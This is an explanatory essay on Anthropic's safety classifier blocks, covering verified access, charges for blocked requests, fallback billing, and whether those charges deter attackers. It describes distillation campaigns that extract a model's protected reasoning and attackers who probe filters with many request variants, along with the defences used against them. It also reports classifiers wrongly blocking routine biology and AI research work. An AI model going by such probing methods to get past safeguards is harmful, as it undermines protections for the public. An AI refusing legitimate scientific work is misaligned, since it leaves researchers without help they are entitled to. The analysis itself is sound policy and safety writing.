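The purpose of those filters probably explains this. Biologists can get access by proving who they are, but a company building a rival model would only confirm Anthropic's reason for blocking it by doing the same. That reason doesn't apply to most academic safety groups, which can't compete with Anthropic.

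The gap may not matter much for everyday coding, since a safety group can use Opus 5, which has no fallback for frontier AI development. Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internal parts, so they usually work on open-weight models and would use Claude mainly to write code. The gap matters more for researchers who study whether Claude's written reasoning matches its behaviour. They can read an open-weight model's reasoning, but their findings may not hold for Claude, and Anthropic's own staff would be best placed to check.

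Anthropic could fix this with a small programme that lets approved academics see the full reasoning for a limited number of requests, under a contract that forbids training on it. A study of a model's honesty might need a few thousand answers, far fewer than it generally takes to copy the model through its reasoning. Until such a programme exists, a safety group can apply only where its work overlaps with another field. For instance, a team that tests how well models find software flaws might qualify for the cybersecurity programme, but this would loosen only the cybersecurity filters.

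### Deciding whether to apply

An application makes sense when

P × S × L > A,

where P is the chance of approval, S the share of lost time that access would save, L the hours that blocks cost the laboratory in a year, and A the hours needed to apply and meet the conditions. If P and S are both one half and A is 40 hours, the laboratory should apply if it loses more than 160 hours a year. The imaginary laboratory of eight in the earlier cost estimate lost 11 hours in the low case and 802 in the high one, so it should forget about access in the first case and apply at once in the second. These values of P, S and A are guesses, and if the access lasts for several years, a smaller loss would justify the effort.

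Before starting on the forms, a laboratory should work through the following:

- Look up the category of the blocks. Verification for biology won't change a block on AI development.
- Try a sample of the blocked tasks on a model with looser public filters, such as Opus 5. If the answers are good enough, there is no need to apply.
- Find out who can sign for the institution, and show that person the terms on liability and incident reporting early.
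- Ask whoever is responsible for data protection if the provider may store patient records and partners' data for 30 days.
- Describe the planned work broadly enough to cover the next year, and name the funders and the people who will use the results. A military funder will probably prompt more questions.
- Check that the access will work in the cloud service and software that the laboratory already uses. After approval, an administrator may also have to switch it on for each person.
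- Keep another model ready. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access after granting it, and when export controls interrupted Mythos 5 in the summer, it restored the model first to a set of US organisations.

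## Working out what a blocked request costs on the bill

Researchers who are waiting for verified access, or can't get it, will keep having requests blocked. Since September 2026 Anthropic has charged for some of these even when the customer gets no answer. The charge is typically a few cents, but it grows with the length of the conversation, and a badly configured retry can cost more than ten times as much as the block itself.

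### Tokens and caching

AI companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text about four characters long, or three quarters of an English word. They charge one price for input, which is everything the model reads, and a higher price for output, which is everything it writes. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the same text would be billed at full price each time without prompt caching. With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when later requests reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most models and a fortieth ($0.20 per million tokens) on Fable 5.2.

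Each model has its own cache, so when a block moves a conversation to another model, the new model has to store the whole conversation from scratch. In a long session, this can be the largest cost of a block.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

When Anthropic introduced classifier blocks in its API with the Claude 4 models of 2025, it charged for them. In its developer guide, *Streaming refusals*, it warned that customers would pay for output tokens "up until the refusal". Customers evidently also paid for blocks that produced no output, since Anthropic later announced that it would stop charging for those. Failed requests are generally free, according to Anthropic's *How will I be billed for Claude API use?*, but this didn't cover blocked requests because the API reports them as successes.

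From 2 June 2026, customers of the Claude API paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Fable 5 came out a week later with a very broad biology filter. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the billing changes would spare customers token costs in most cases of fallback. Customers still paid for requests blocked after the model had started writing.

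On 24 September, after just under four months, Anthropic announced that it was "resuming billing" for requests blocked before any output in three categories: biology, frontier model development, and reasoning extraction, the category closest to distillation. The change applies on every platform, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

Anthropic's developer guide says it charges for blocked requests to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". An attacker who tries thousands of variations of a request to get one past a filter now pays for every failure. The worry about scale is easiest to understand for distillation, given the thousands of fraudulent accounts behind it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent,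 but that evidence isn't specifically about the charges.

Anthropic chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them, though its published figures aren't enough to tell how many blocks are mistakes. This implies that it measures more false positives in cybersecurity, where it still doesn't charge for requests blocked before any output.

### The current rules

| Category of block | Before any output | Mid-stream | Counts against API rate limits |
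| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology ("bio") | Charged | Charged | Yes |
| Frontier model development ("frontier_llm") | Charged | Charged | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction ("reasoning_extraction") | Charged | Charged | Yes |
| Cybersecurity ("cyber") | Free | Charged | Yes |
| Other harms ("general_harms") | Free | Charged | Yes |
| No named category | Free | Charged | Yes |

If a request is blocked before any output and the block is charged, the customer pays the blocking model's normal input price. If the block comes mid-stream, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model had already written, even though Anthropic tells developers to treat that text as incomplete and discard it.

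The table covers only classifier blocks. Customers pay the ordinary price for a refusal written by the main model, whatever the subject. They also pay if their software disconnects or times out during a request that would otherwise have succeeded.

Rate limits cap how much a customer may send in a given time. Blocked requests count towards these limits even when they are free, so a security team whose requests keep getting blocked could use up its allowance without being charged.

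Reasoning extraction can be the most wasteful category, because Anthropic recommends no fallback model for it and the customer may pay without getting an answer. Suppose a researcher uses Fable 5.2 to grade 10,000 answers, with one 3,000-token request per answer, and the form the model fills in has a "reasoning" field. If the classifier blocks every request, the researcher pays $240 for 30 million input tokens and gets no grades. A script that stops after the first few blocks would limit the loss to a few cents.

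### Paying for the second attempt

When a request falls back to a second model, the customer pays for that model's work, and also for the first model's if its block arrived mid-stream or belongs to one of the three charged categories. A developer can name up to three fallback models. If the second model blocks the request too, the same rules apply to its attempt, at its own prices.

Fallback credit reduces the cost of the second attempt but doesn't refund the first. Normally, the customer would pay the higher storage price on the second model for a conversation that was already in the first model's cache. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that the credit lets the customer pay as though the conversation had been on the second model all along.

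Anthropic applies the credit automatically if the developer uses its server-side fallback or the retry tool in its programming kits. A developer who writes the retry by hand has to take a token (here a coded string, not a piece of text) from the blocked response and send it back with the second request. The conditions are strict:

- The retry must arrive within five minutes.
- The instructions, messages and tool definitions must match the blocked request exactly, apart from any partial answer that the second model is continuing.
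- The second model must be one that Anthropic permits. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the choices are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. For Sonnet 5.5, the only choice is Sonnet 5.

There is no credit if the first model had nothing in its cache. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* states this for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's cloud services. The credit can also fail after the model has used tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. In some of these cases, the customer can only start again without the credit and pay for the searches a second time.

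Batches and Claude Haiku 5.5 are exceptions, with no server-side fallback and no credit. Batches cost half price, but the customer has to collect the blocked items and resubmit them. If 300 items of 10,000 tokens each come back blocked in biology, the customer pays about $12 for them on Fable 5.2 and another $7.50 for Opus 5 to read them in a second batch, plus the cost of its output. When a customer retries after a Haiku 5.5 block, they pay the full price of storing the conversation again.

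A fallback can also fail because the second model has reached its own rate limit. The API then returns the original block, and the customer pays for it if it falls in a charged category.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 has built up a conversation of 200,000 tokens. Of these, 195,000 are in the cache, and the other 5,000 are new results from a tool. The biology classifier blocks the next request before any output, and Opus 5 takes over and writes an answer of 2,000 tokens. In dollars, each attempt costs

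(C × c + N × n + O × o) / 1,000,000,

where C is the number of tokens read from the cache, N the number of new input tokens, O the number of output tokens, and c, n and o the prices per million of each.

For Fable 5.2, c is $0.20, n is $10 (the price of storing new text for five minutes) and o is $40. For Opus 5, the figures are $0.50, $6.25 and $25. Opus 4.8, which takes over requests blocked for cybersecurity reasons in most of Anthropic's apps, costs the same as Opus 5. In late November, Anthropic's developer guide did not yet list Fable 5.2, so the example assumes that the rules for Fable 5.1 still apply.

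The last column shows a biology block that arrives after Fable 5.2 has written 1,000 tokens, with Opus 5 then starting the answer again.

| | Biology, before output | Cybersecurity, before output | Biology, mid-stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2 reads 195,000 cached tokens | $0.039 | Free | $0.039 |
| Fable 5.2 reads and stores 5,000 new tokens | $0.050 | Free | $0.050 |
| Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 tokens | | | $0.040 |
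| Opus takes over 195,000 tokens, with the credit | $0.098 | $0.098 | $0.098 |
| Opus reads and stores 5,000 new tokens | $0.031 | $0.031 | $0.031 |
| Opus writes 2,000 tokens | $0.050 | $0.050 | $0.050 |
| **Total** | **$0.27** | **$0.18** | **$0.31** |
| **Total without the credit** | **$1.39** | **$1.30** | **$1.43** |

The September rule accounts for the 9-cent difference between the first two columns. The fallback credit is worth $1.12, so a developer who writes the retry incorrectly and loses that credit loses far more than Anthropic charges for the block. If the software displays the answer as the model writes it, Opus can continue from the partial text instead of starting again, which reduces the mid-stream total to about 29 cents.

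The request would have cost 17 cents if Fable 5.2 had answered it. A blocked cybersecurity request therefore costs about a cent more than an unblocked one, even though the fallback model, Opus, has lower list prices. This is because cache reads cost two and a half times as much on Opus as on Fable 5.2, and a long conversation consists mostly of cached text.

Most of the figures change if the conversation is not in the cache. Reading all 200,000 tokens and blocking the request would then cost $1.60 on Fable 5.2. If an agent is blocked overnight, even the one-hour cache will have expired by morning. Storing the conversation again on Fable 5.2 costs $2.00, over 20 times the charge for the block that stopped the agent.

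If the agent tried Fable 5.2 first at each of its next 50 steps and got a biology block every time, the blocks alone would add about $4.45 to the bill. Anthropic's server-side fallback usually avoids this by staying with the fallback model, and a hand-written retry should do the same.

These charges are invented, but in one real case, Constantinides and Quick asked Opus 5.5 about removing human DNA from patient samples and the refusal cost them two cents. A request of about 5,000 tokens would cost that much at the model's price of $4 per million input tokens.

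Lost staff time costs much more than the charges for blocked requests. The imaginary laboratory of eight had between 25 and 792 refused tasks a year. At 9 cents each, the charges come to between $2 and about $70, compared with $700 to $48,000 in lost time. Even if every block cost $1.60, the charges in the high case would be less than $1,300.

### Subscriptions

People who pay a monthly fee for Claude's apps have a usage allowance rather than a bill for each request. Anthropic does not seem to have explained how a blocked request counts against that allowance. Its developer guide says that blocked requests count towards rate limits, but those are the limits for the API.

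Blocks probably use up some of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic reportedly expected the new charges to affect a small share of its app users, and for subscribers the effect would most likely be a smaller allowance. Those who buy extra usage beyond their plan may also pay for blocks directly. Anyone who gets a biology block in an app could compare the usage shown in their account settings before and after it, though a long answer from the fallback model would also use some of the allowance.

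Subscribers on the Max, Ultra and Team plans also get monthly API credits, which don't cover usage in Claude Code or the apps. Anthropic applies these before any credits the customer has bought, and unused ones expire at the end of each billing cycle. A researcher who sends only a few API requests a month may therefore never pay cash for a blocked request.

### Other providers

A developer on Google's forum reports that Google has moved toward charging for refused requests, as Anthropic has, but by a different method. According to the post, *Issue*, Google blocked unsafe prompts to Gemini 3 Pro before the model ran and charged nothing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the developer writes, Google adds a hidden safety instruction to the prompt. The model then processes the full prompt, reasons about it and generates a polite refusal, and the customer pays for all of it, including the hidden instruction.

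This is only one user's report unless Google's documentation confirms it. The post includes no invoice or token counts, and an outsider can't see a hidden instruction directly. A developer could look for signs of one by comparing a prompt's length with the number of input tokens on the bill, although Google might leave its own instruction out of that number.

If the report is right, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals are model refusals, not classifier blocks. Anthropic charges for model refusals too, and did so even during its free period. Google's practice would be new because it had replaced a free block with a refusal that costs money, without marking the response. The developer asks Google to return to free blocks, or to label these responses and not charge for them, or at least to show the added instruction so customers can check their costs.

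OpenAI's charges for blocked requests are less clear. It returned biosecurity blocks on GPT-5 as errors, and if it treats errors as Anthropic treats failed requests, those blocks were free. But a model may do a lot of reasoning before a filter stops its answer, and the usage figures may include that reasoning. A laboratory comparing providers can find out by looking up its charges for a day on which it had several blocks.

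### Checking an invoice and asking for a refund

The main usage figures in a Claude response cover only the attempt that produced the final answer, so their total leaves out any blocked attempt that was charged. A separate list, "usage.iterations", records every attempt, but it includes token counts for the free ones, so adding up the whole list overestimates the bill.

The developer can calculate the right amount from that list by first leaving out attempts in the free categories that were blocked before any output. For each remaining attempt, they can multiply the cached, new and output token counts by the matching prices for the model that ran it, then add up the results. Common reasons for a mismatch with the bill are fast mode, which doubles Fable 5.2's prices, and US-only processing, which adds 10%.

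A laboratory can then compare the result with Anthropic's own figures. The Billing page of the Claude Console, the company's website for developers, shows the charges for the current period. Since 29 October, customers have also been able to use the Usage and Cost Analytics API, which breaks costs down by model, workspace, API key and user. Anthropic does not mention a breakdown by blocked request, so a laboratory still needs its own log of blocks. Giving each automated pipeline its own API key makes the comparison much easier.

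Customers who buy through another company may see less detail on their bill. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic converts all usage into units worth one cent each, and the Amazon bill shows only a single line for the total, while the Claude Console has the detailed breakdown. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon sends the invoice itself, so questions about a charge should probably go to Amazon first.

To confirm that the fallback credit was applied, the developer can check the second attempt's token counts. Many tokens should have been read from the cache and few newly stored. If nearly 200,000 tokens were newly stored in a case like the worked example, the credit was not applied.

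Anthropic does not appear to have a set procedure for refunding mistaken blocks. A customer has the best case when the charge breaks the published rules, for example if Anthropic charged for a cybersecurity block that occurred before any output, or if its server-side fallback failed to apply the credit. Support staff can check billing errors like these against the logs. The rules allow Anthropic to charge for a biology block even if it was a false positive, so the customer has a weaker case and any refund would be voluntary.

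Either request should go to customer support with the same details as a report of a false block, plus the token counts and the amount in dispute. It makes sense to collect blocks for a month and send them together, because a 9-cent refund isn't worth an hour of work. Large customers could also ask for a contract clause that automatically credits them for confirmed false blocks.

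## Judging whether charging for blocked requests is fair

The charge for a typical blocked biology request is about 9 cents, which is trivial compared with the value of the working time the block can waste. But a scientist whose request was harmless is paying for the provider's mistake. A provider that earns money from its mistakes may also try less hard to avoid them, and the additional blocks could waste working time worth far more than 9 cents.

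Few people seem to have published a view on the change Anthropic made on 24 September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), a news report, points out in its subheading that Anthropic can block a legitimate request and charge for it without giving an answer. Other objections are about Google's charges or hidden reasoning, but most also apply to Anthropic.

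### The case for charging

Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to deter attackers. Free blocks are a real weakness because they let an attacker probe a filter and pay only for the attempt that gets through. Blocks were free for nearly four months, which gave Anthropic time to see how attackers behaved, but it doesn't seem to have published what it saw.

Blocked requests also use computing power, and if the blocked customer doesn't pay for it, other customers will, through slightly higher prices. However, a blocked cybersecurity request presumably uses about as much computing power as a blocked biology request, and when the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges only for the biology request. So computing costs can't be the main reason for the rule. There is also a decent argument for spreading those costs over all customers, because a filter against biological weapons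 protects everybody, including programmers who never trigger it.

A third argument is that the charge affects few legitimate users, since Anthropic reportedly said that 99.7% of its app users were unaffected. That limits the total harm, but it doesn't make any single charge fairer. If mistakes are as rare as Anthropic says, refunds would also be cheap. Suppose that 0.1% of all requests were wrongly blocked and charged 9 cents each, and that the average request brought in 17 cents, as an answered request did in the worked example of a bill. Refunding every mistake would cost Anthropic about 0.05% of its revenue from requests, though finding out which blocks were mistakes would be harder than paying the refunds.

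Charging for an unsuccessful request isn't unusual. Governments commonly keep the fee when they turn down a visa application, partly to cover the work and partly to discourage hopeless applications. But visa applicants can usually read the criteria before paying, while AI companies publish only an outline of their criteria for blocking requests.

### The case against

The people whose work the filters interrupt most also pay the most for blocked requests. A virologist pays this charge far more often than a web designer, whose requests are almost never blocked. The virologist gets nothing for that money unless a fallback model answers, and then has to pay for that answer as well.

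In a post on Google's forum titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a developer objected to paying for computing that "produces zero value" and accused Google of shifting the cost of its safety system onto users. Anthropic's practice is fairer than the one this developer describes, because customers can at least see which blocked requests they paid for.

In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects to hidden reasoning, arguing that users pay for the tokens in which a model reasons and need to read them because they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Under Anthropic's rules, a researcher can pay for reasoning that they see only in summary, then pay again for a blocked request to see the original. Most developers can probably manage with the summary, but a researcher who studies whether a model's reasoning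 is honest needs the original.

Users also have little control over how often the filters make mistakes. Mistakes may rise for a while when Anthropic adjusts a classifier "to respond to new threats", as its spokesperson put it to Fortune in June. Since September, customers have paid for those extra mistakes, although Anthropic decides when to adjust the classifiers.

Charging for blocked requests is hardest to defend in AI development, where Anthropic is also protecting its business. A biologist who pays for a mistaken block is at least contributing to a filter that protects the public, while an AI researcher who pays for one is helping to enforce a contract term against Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could reply that its customers agreed to the term. That is a fair answer to a company secretly building a rival model, but not to a researcher who kept to the terms and was blocked anyway.

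### When a block does more good than harm

Whether the charge makes a provider block too much depends on how much it ought to block. By the rule behind the safety margin, it should block a request when

pH > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L / (L + H),

where p is the chance that the request is misuse, H the harm of letting misuse through and L the loss from blocking a legitimate user. The earlier calculation ignored the question of who bears that loss. Suppose a wrongful block costs a scientist five minutes, worth $5, and misuse would do $5 million of harm. The threshold is then about one in a million. A provider that bears only a share a of the scientist's loss, and thinks only of its own costs, will use aL instead of L. If a is 10%, the provider counts a loss of 50 cents, and its threshold falls to about one in 10 million.

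The difference can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 virology requests, 1,000 are above the one-in-a-million threshold. Another 9,000 fall between the two thresholds and have an average chance of misuse of three in 10 million. Blocking those 9,000 does more harm than good, because it prevents an expected $13,500 of harm but costs scientists $45,000. The provider still blocks them because it bears only $4,500 of that loss.

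This calculation assumes that the provider takes the whole of H into account. If it bears only a share b of the harm from misuse, its threshold becomes

aL / (aL + bH),

which is practically the same as the right threshold when a and b are equal. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it would bear only a small part of the harm from an engineered pandemic. It is therefore not obvious that providers block too much overall. Still, b is probably larger than a for most misuse, because an attack traced to a model would bring lawsuits and headlines, while hardly anyone would blame the provider for a vaccine that arrived six months late.

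### How the charge changes the provider's incentives

A provider that earns f from each blocked request can subtract it from its own share of the loss. If we again assume that it takes the whole of H into account, it will block when pH + f > (1 − p)aL, which gives a threshold of

(aL − f) / (aL + H).

If the loss is 50 cents, a charge of 9 cents moves the threshold from one in 10 million to about one in 12 million. That change is small, and the real effect is even smaller because part of the 9 cents covers computing.

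The charge matters more when a long conversation is no longer in the cache. In the worked example, the charge for a block then rose to $1.60, more than the 50 cents the provider loses. On these figures, the provider would gain from the block even if it knew the request was harmless. The charge grows with the length of the conversation, but the provider's loss from a wrongful block doesn't grow in the same way.

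Revenue from blocks can also weaken the case for a better classifier. Suppose an improvement would cost $450,000 and prevent a million wrongful blocks a year. If each wrongful block costs the provider 50 cents, the improvement saves $500,000 in the first year, more than it costs. But if the provider also earns 9 cents from each block, it loses $90,000 in revenue, so the benefit falls to $410,000 and the improvement no longer pays for itself that year. This example is deliberately close to break-even, and in most cases a 9-cent charge wouldn't change the decision.

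One could reply that a provider that blocks too much will lose customers. If one wrongful block in 1,000 drives away a customer who would have brought in $2,000 of profit, each wrongful block costs the provider $2 on average, over 20 times what it earns by charging for the request.

Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on AI research after what Fortune (2026) called a wave of backlash, and it loosened its biology filter in August. But requests blocked before any output were still free then, so the August update shows only that Anthropic will improve a filter when most blocks earn it nothing. Its next revision of the biology rules will be a better test.

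Small fields can put less pressure on an AI company. If all of the roughly 30,000 people qualified for advanced work with viruses used Claude and spent $2,000 a year each, losing them all would cost Anthropic $60 million a year in sales. Fortune put the company's value at $965 billion in June. A large drug company can threaten to take its business elsewhere, and patients with everyday health questions are numerous enough to matter. Academic virologists are neither rich nor numerous, so Anthropic may hardly notice if they switch to another company's model, and competition probably protects them least.

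### Whether the charge deters attackers

An attacker cares about the price of each answer that gets through. If a filter blocks a share β of the attacker's requests, there are β / (1 − β) blocked requests for every successful one. The price of a successful answer is then

i + o + i × β / (1 − β),

where i is the price of the input and o the price of the output. The last term is zero if blocks are free. For a request of 3,000 tokens to Claude Fable 5.2 and an answer of 2,000 tokens, i is 2.4 cents and o is 8 cents.

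| Share of requests blocked | Price per answer if blocks are free | Price per answer if blocks cost money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $0.10 | $0.13 |
| 90% | $0.10 | $0.32 |
| 99% | $0.10 | $2.48 |

So charging for blocked requests adds little to a distiller's costs unless the filter already stops nearly everything. If the filter blocks 99% of attempts, the charge raises the price of a million answers from about $104,000 to $2.5 million. This is the best case for Anthropic's rule, and the higher price might persuade a distiller to spend the money on something else.

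Charging for blocked requests might not deter a rich company from collecting a model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Fable 5.2 had blocked 16 million requests of 3,000 tokens each, the charges would have come to $384,000, or $16 per account. A company with a $100 million budget for training models would have spent about 0.4% of it on these charges, and even less if some accounts ran on stolen cards or free credits.

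The same price can be a much heavier burden on an honest user. The researcher whose 10,000 grading requests were all blocked for containing a "reasoning" field would pay $240, which is 24% of the budget of a doctoral student with $1,000 to spend on computing. Most laboratories would lose far less, since the imaginary laboratory of eight would pay about $70 a year even in the high case. The charge can therefore hurt a student who leaves a script running, even though it is too small to stop a well-funded distiller.

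The charge is an even weaker deterrent in biology. A thousand versions of a 1,000-token request cost $8 on Fable 5.2 if the filter blocks them all. Nobody serious about building a biological weapon would give up over $8, and the risk of losing the account and drawing Anthropic's attention must worry them far more. Honest biologists may even pay more in charges for each successful answer than careful attackers do, if filters in real use block routine biology more often than concealed threats, as they did in the agent tests by Wintermute and colleagues.

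### What the October results say about charging

On 12 October 2026, 18 days after the charges began, Anthropic reported that it had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the same range, reporting that extracted reasoning tokens fell to a level "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

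According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's technical report covers access restrictions, detection systems and account bans. A two-stage classifier screens for requests meant to recover the model's protected reasoning. Anthropic also restricted the transfer of reasoning records between models, conversations and accounts. It closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Radar Digital mentions the charges only as a consequence for legitimate developers, so by its description, Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the fall to charging.

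The timing also makes it hard to give charging much credit, because Anthropic introduced at least one important restriction before the charges. From 31 August, new API accounts could no longer edit the earlier context around the model's reasoning on certain models. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit that context, but says that distillers commonly do it too. The restriction applies to every API account on Fable 5.2. Some honest developers had to update their software because of it, but nobody pays for a request as a result.

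The 90 to 99 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate for its own platform. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, and that it didn't know how long the results would last. A well-funded distiller may just need a few months to adapt.

OpenAI's results suggest that technical measures alone can achieve a great deal. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract protected reasoning from the company's models, which had begun by early July. O'Shei reports that by November, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's internal tests, down from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI now scans what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and it drops the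 reasoning if somebody edits an earlier message. O'Shei doesn't mention any charge. However, these tests measure how often attacks work, not how many attackers give up, so a charge could still have some additional effect.

Anthropic could test whether charging deters people from trying again, because it still doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output. It could compare how often accounts kept sending similar requests after a block, before and after 24 September, in the charged and free categories. If that rate fell much more in the charged categories, it would be evidence of deterrence. The comparison would be more reliable for biology than for distillation, where many other defences changed at about the same time.

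### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should generally pay for it. This is meant to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, since people take more precautions when they have to pay for accidents.

The provider is clearly best placed to prevent mistaken blocks on ordinary biology questions. Anthropic writes the rules, trains the classifier and can see blocks across all its customers, while a scientist can only guess what set the filter off. If 2,000 laboratories each spent ten hours learning to predict the filter, they would use $1.2 million of staff time at $60 an hour, and they might have to start again after the next update. A better classifier helps all of them at once. It is also safer than teaching users to predict the filter, because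 detailed knowledge of what it lets through is useful to attackers.

Some other losses are easier for the user to avoid than for the provider. A few lines of code will stop a script after its first few blocks, and a researcher can remove a "reasoning" field from a grading form in minutes once a block has revealed the problem. Anthropic can't edit the customer's form. So there is a good case that the provider should pay for the first few blocks, and the user should pay if the script then sends the same kind of request another 9,000 times.

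It is less clear whether charging legitimate users for intended blocks is fair. Anthropic says publicly that Fable models don't handle virology, so a virologist who knows this can avoid the charge by sending the question straight to Opus 5. By Calabresi's principle, a virologist who ignores this clear rule should pay. But by the same principle, users shouldn't pay when the rule is vague. The biologists who asked Opus 5.5 about removing human DNA from patient samples couldn't reasonably have known that the filter would stop them, and AI researchers have only a few published examples of what counts as frontier development. Charging for these blocks would be fairer if Anthropic described the limits more precisely.

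Calabresi's principle is meant to keep total costs down, and some people will think it unfair to charge an honest scientist for any block, even one that was easy to avoid. For sums this small, the effect on behaviour seems to matter more. The September rule does badly by that measure because it charges the same rate for the first block as for the thousandth.

### Other ways to charge

A monthly allowance of free blocks would fix much of this. If each account got 100 a month, the imaginary laboratory would normally pay nothing, since it had at most 792 refused tasks a year, or 66 a month. A distiller with 24,000 accounts would get 2.4 million free blocks a month. If it sent 16 million requests in that time and the filter blocked them all, it would still pay for 13.6 million, about $326,000 instead of $384,000. It would need 160,000 accounts to avoid the charges altogether. Anthropic could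 deny distillers most of these free blocks by giving the allowance only to accounts with a few months of normal use and payments, since distillers' accounts often don't last that long.

Charging only after repeated blocks better fits the stated aim of discouraging people who keep trying to get past a filter, but "repeated" is hard to define. If Anthropic counted all blocks, a virologist who asked 20 different questions in a day would look like an attacker. An attacker could avoid a rule that counted only identical requests by changing a word each time. Anthropic would therefore have to count similar requests sent to the same model after a block, and it would sometimes misjudge similarity. Still, honest users whose software moves to a fallback model after the first block would rarely pay, which makes this scheme fair to careful users in every field.

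Refunds after a successful appeal are impractical for small sums, even though they sound fairest. If a specialist needs five minutes to review a block, the review costs about $5, more than 50 times the usual charge. Anthropic could instead review a random sample of a customer's blocks, find the share that were mistaken, and refund that share of the customer's charges for blocks. For a laboratory with $1,000 of these charges, reviewing a sample of 50 blocks would cost $250. That is still a lot, but the findings would also help to improve the classifier.

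A provider could also pay compensation for confirmed mistakes. If it paid the scientist's full $5 loss each time, its own threshold for blocking would move back to the right level, because a would equal 1. But some people would send harmless requests designed to set off the filter and collect the money. A smaller payment, perhaps as usage credit with a monthly cap, would reduce that temptation.

Exempting verified users from the charge would be the simplest scheme to run, because the provider has already checked who they are. But approved life scientists already get looser filters, so they probably have fewer blocked requests to pay for. The exemption would miss researchers with personal accounts, who find it hardest to get verified, and it wouldn't help in AI research, because Anthropic has no verification programme for that field. It makes sense only in addition to a free allowance.

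The choice should probably also differ between categories. For reasoning extraction, a charge beyond a free allowance is reasonable, because distillers send huge numbers of requests and an honest developer can usually fix the problem after the first block. For frontier AI development, Anthropic should at least publish clearer limits before it charges anyone for crossing them. In biology, the charge deters attackers so little that Anthropic would lose almost nothing by dropping it, and the company already operated without it all summer.
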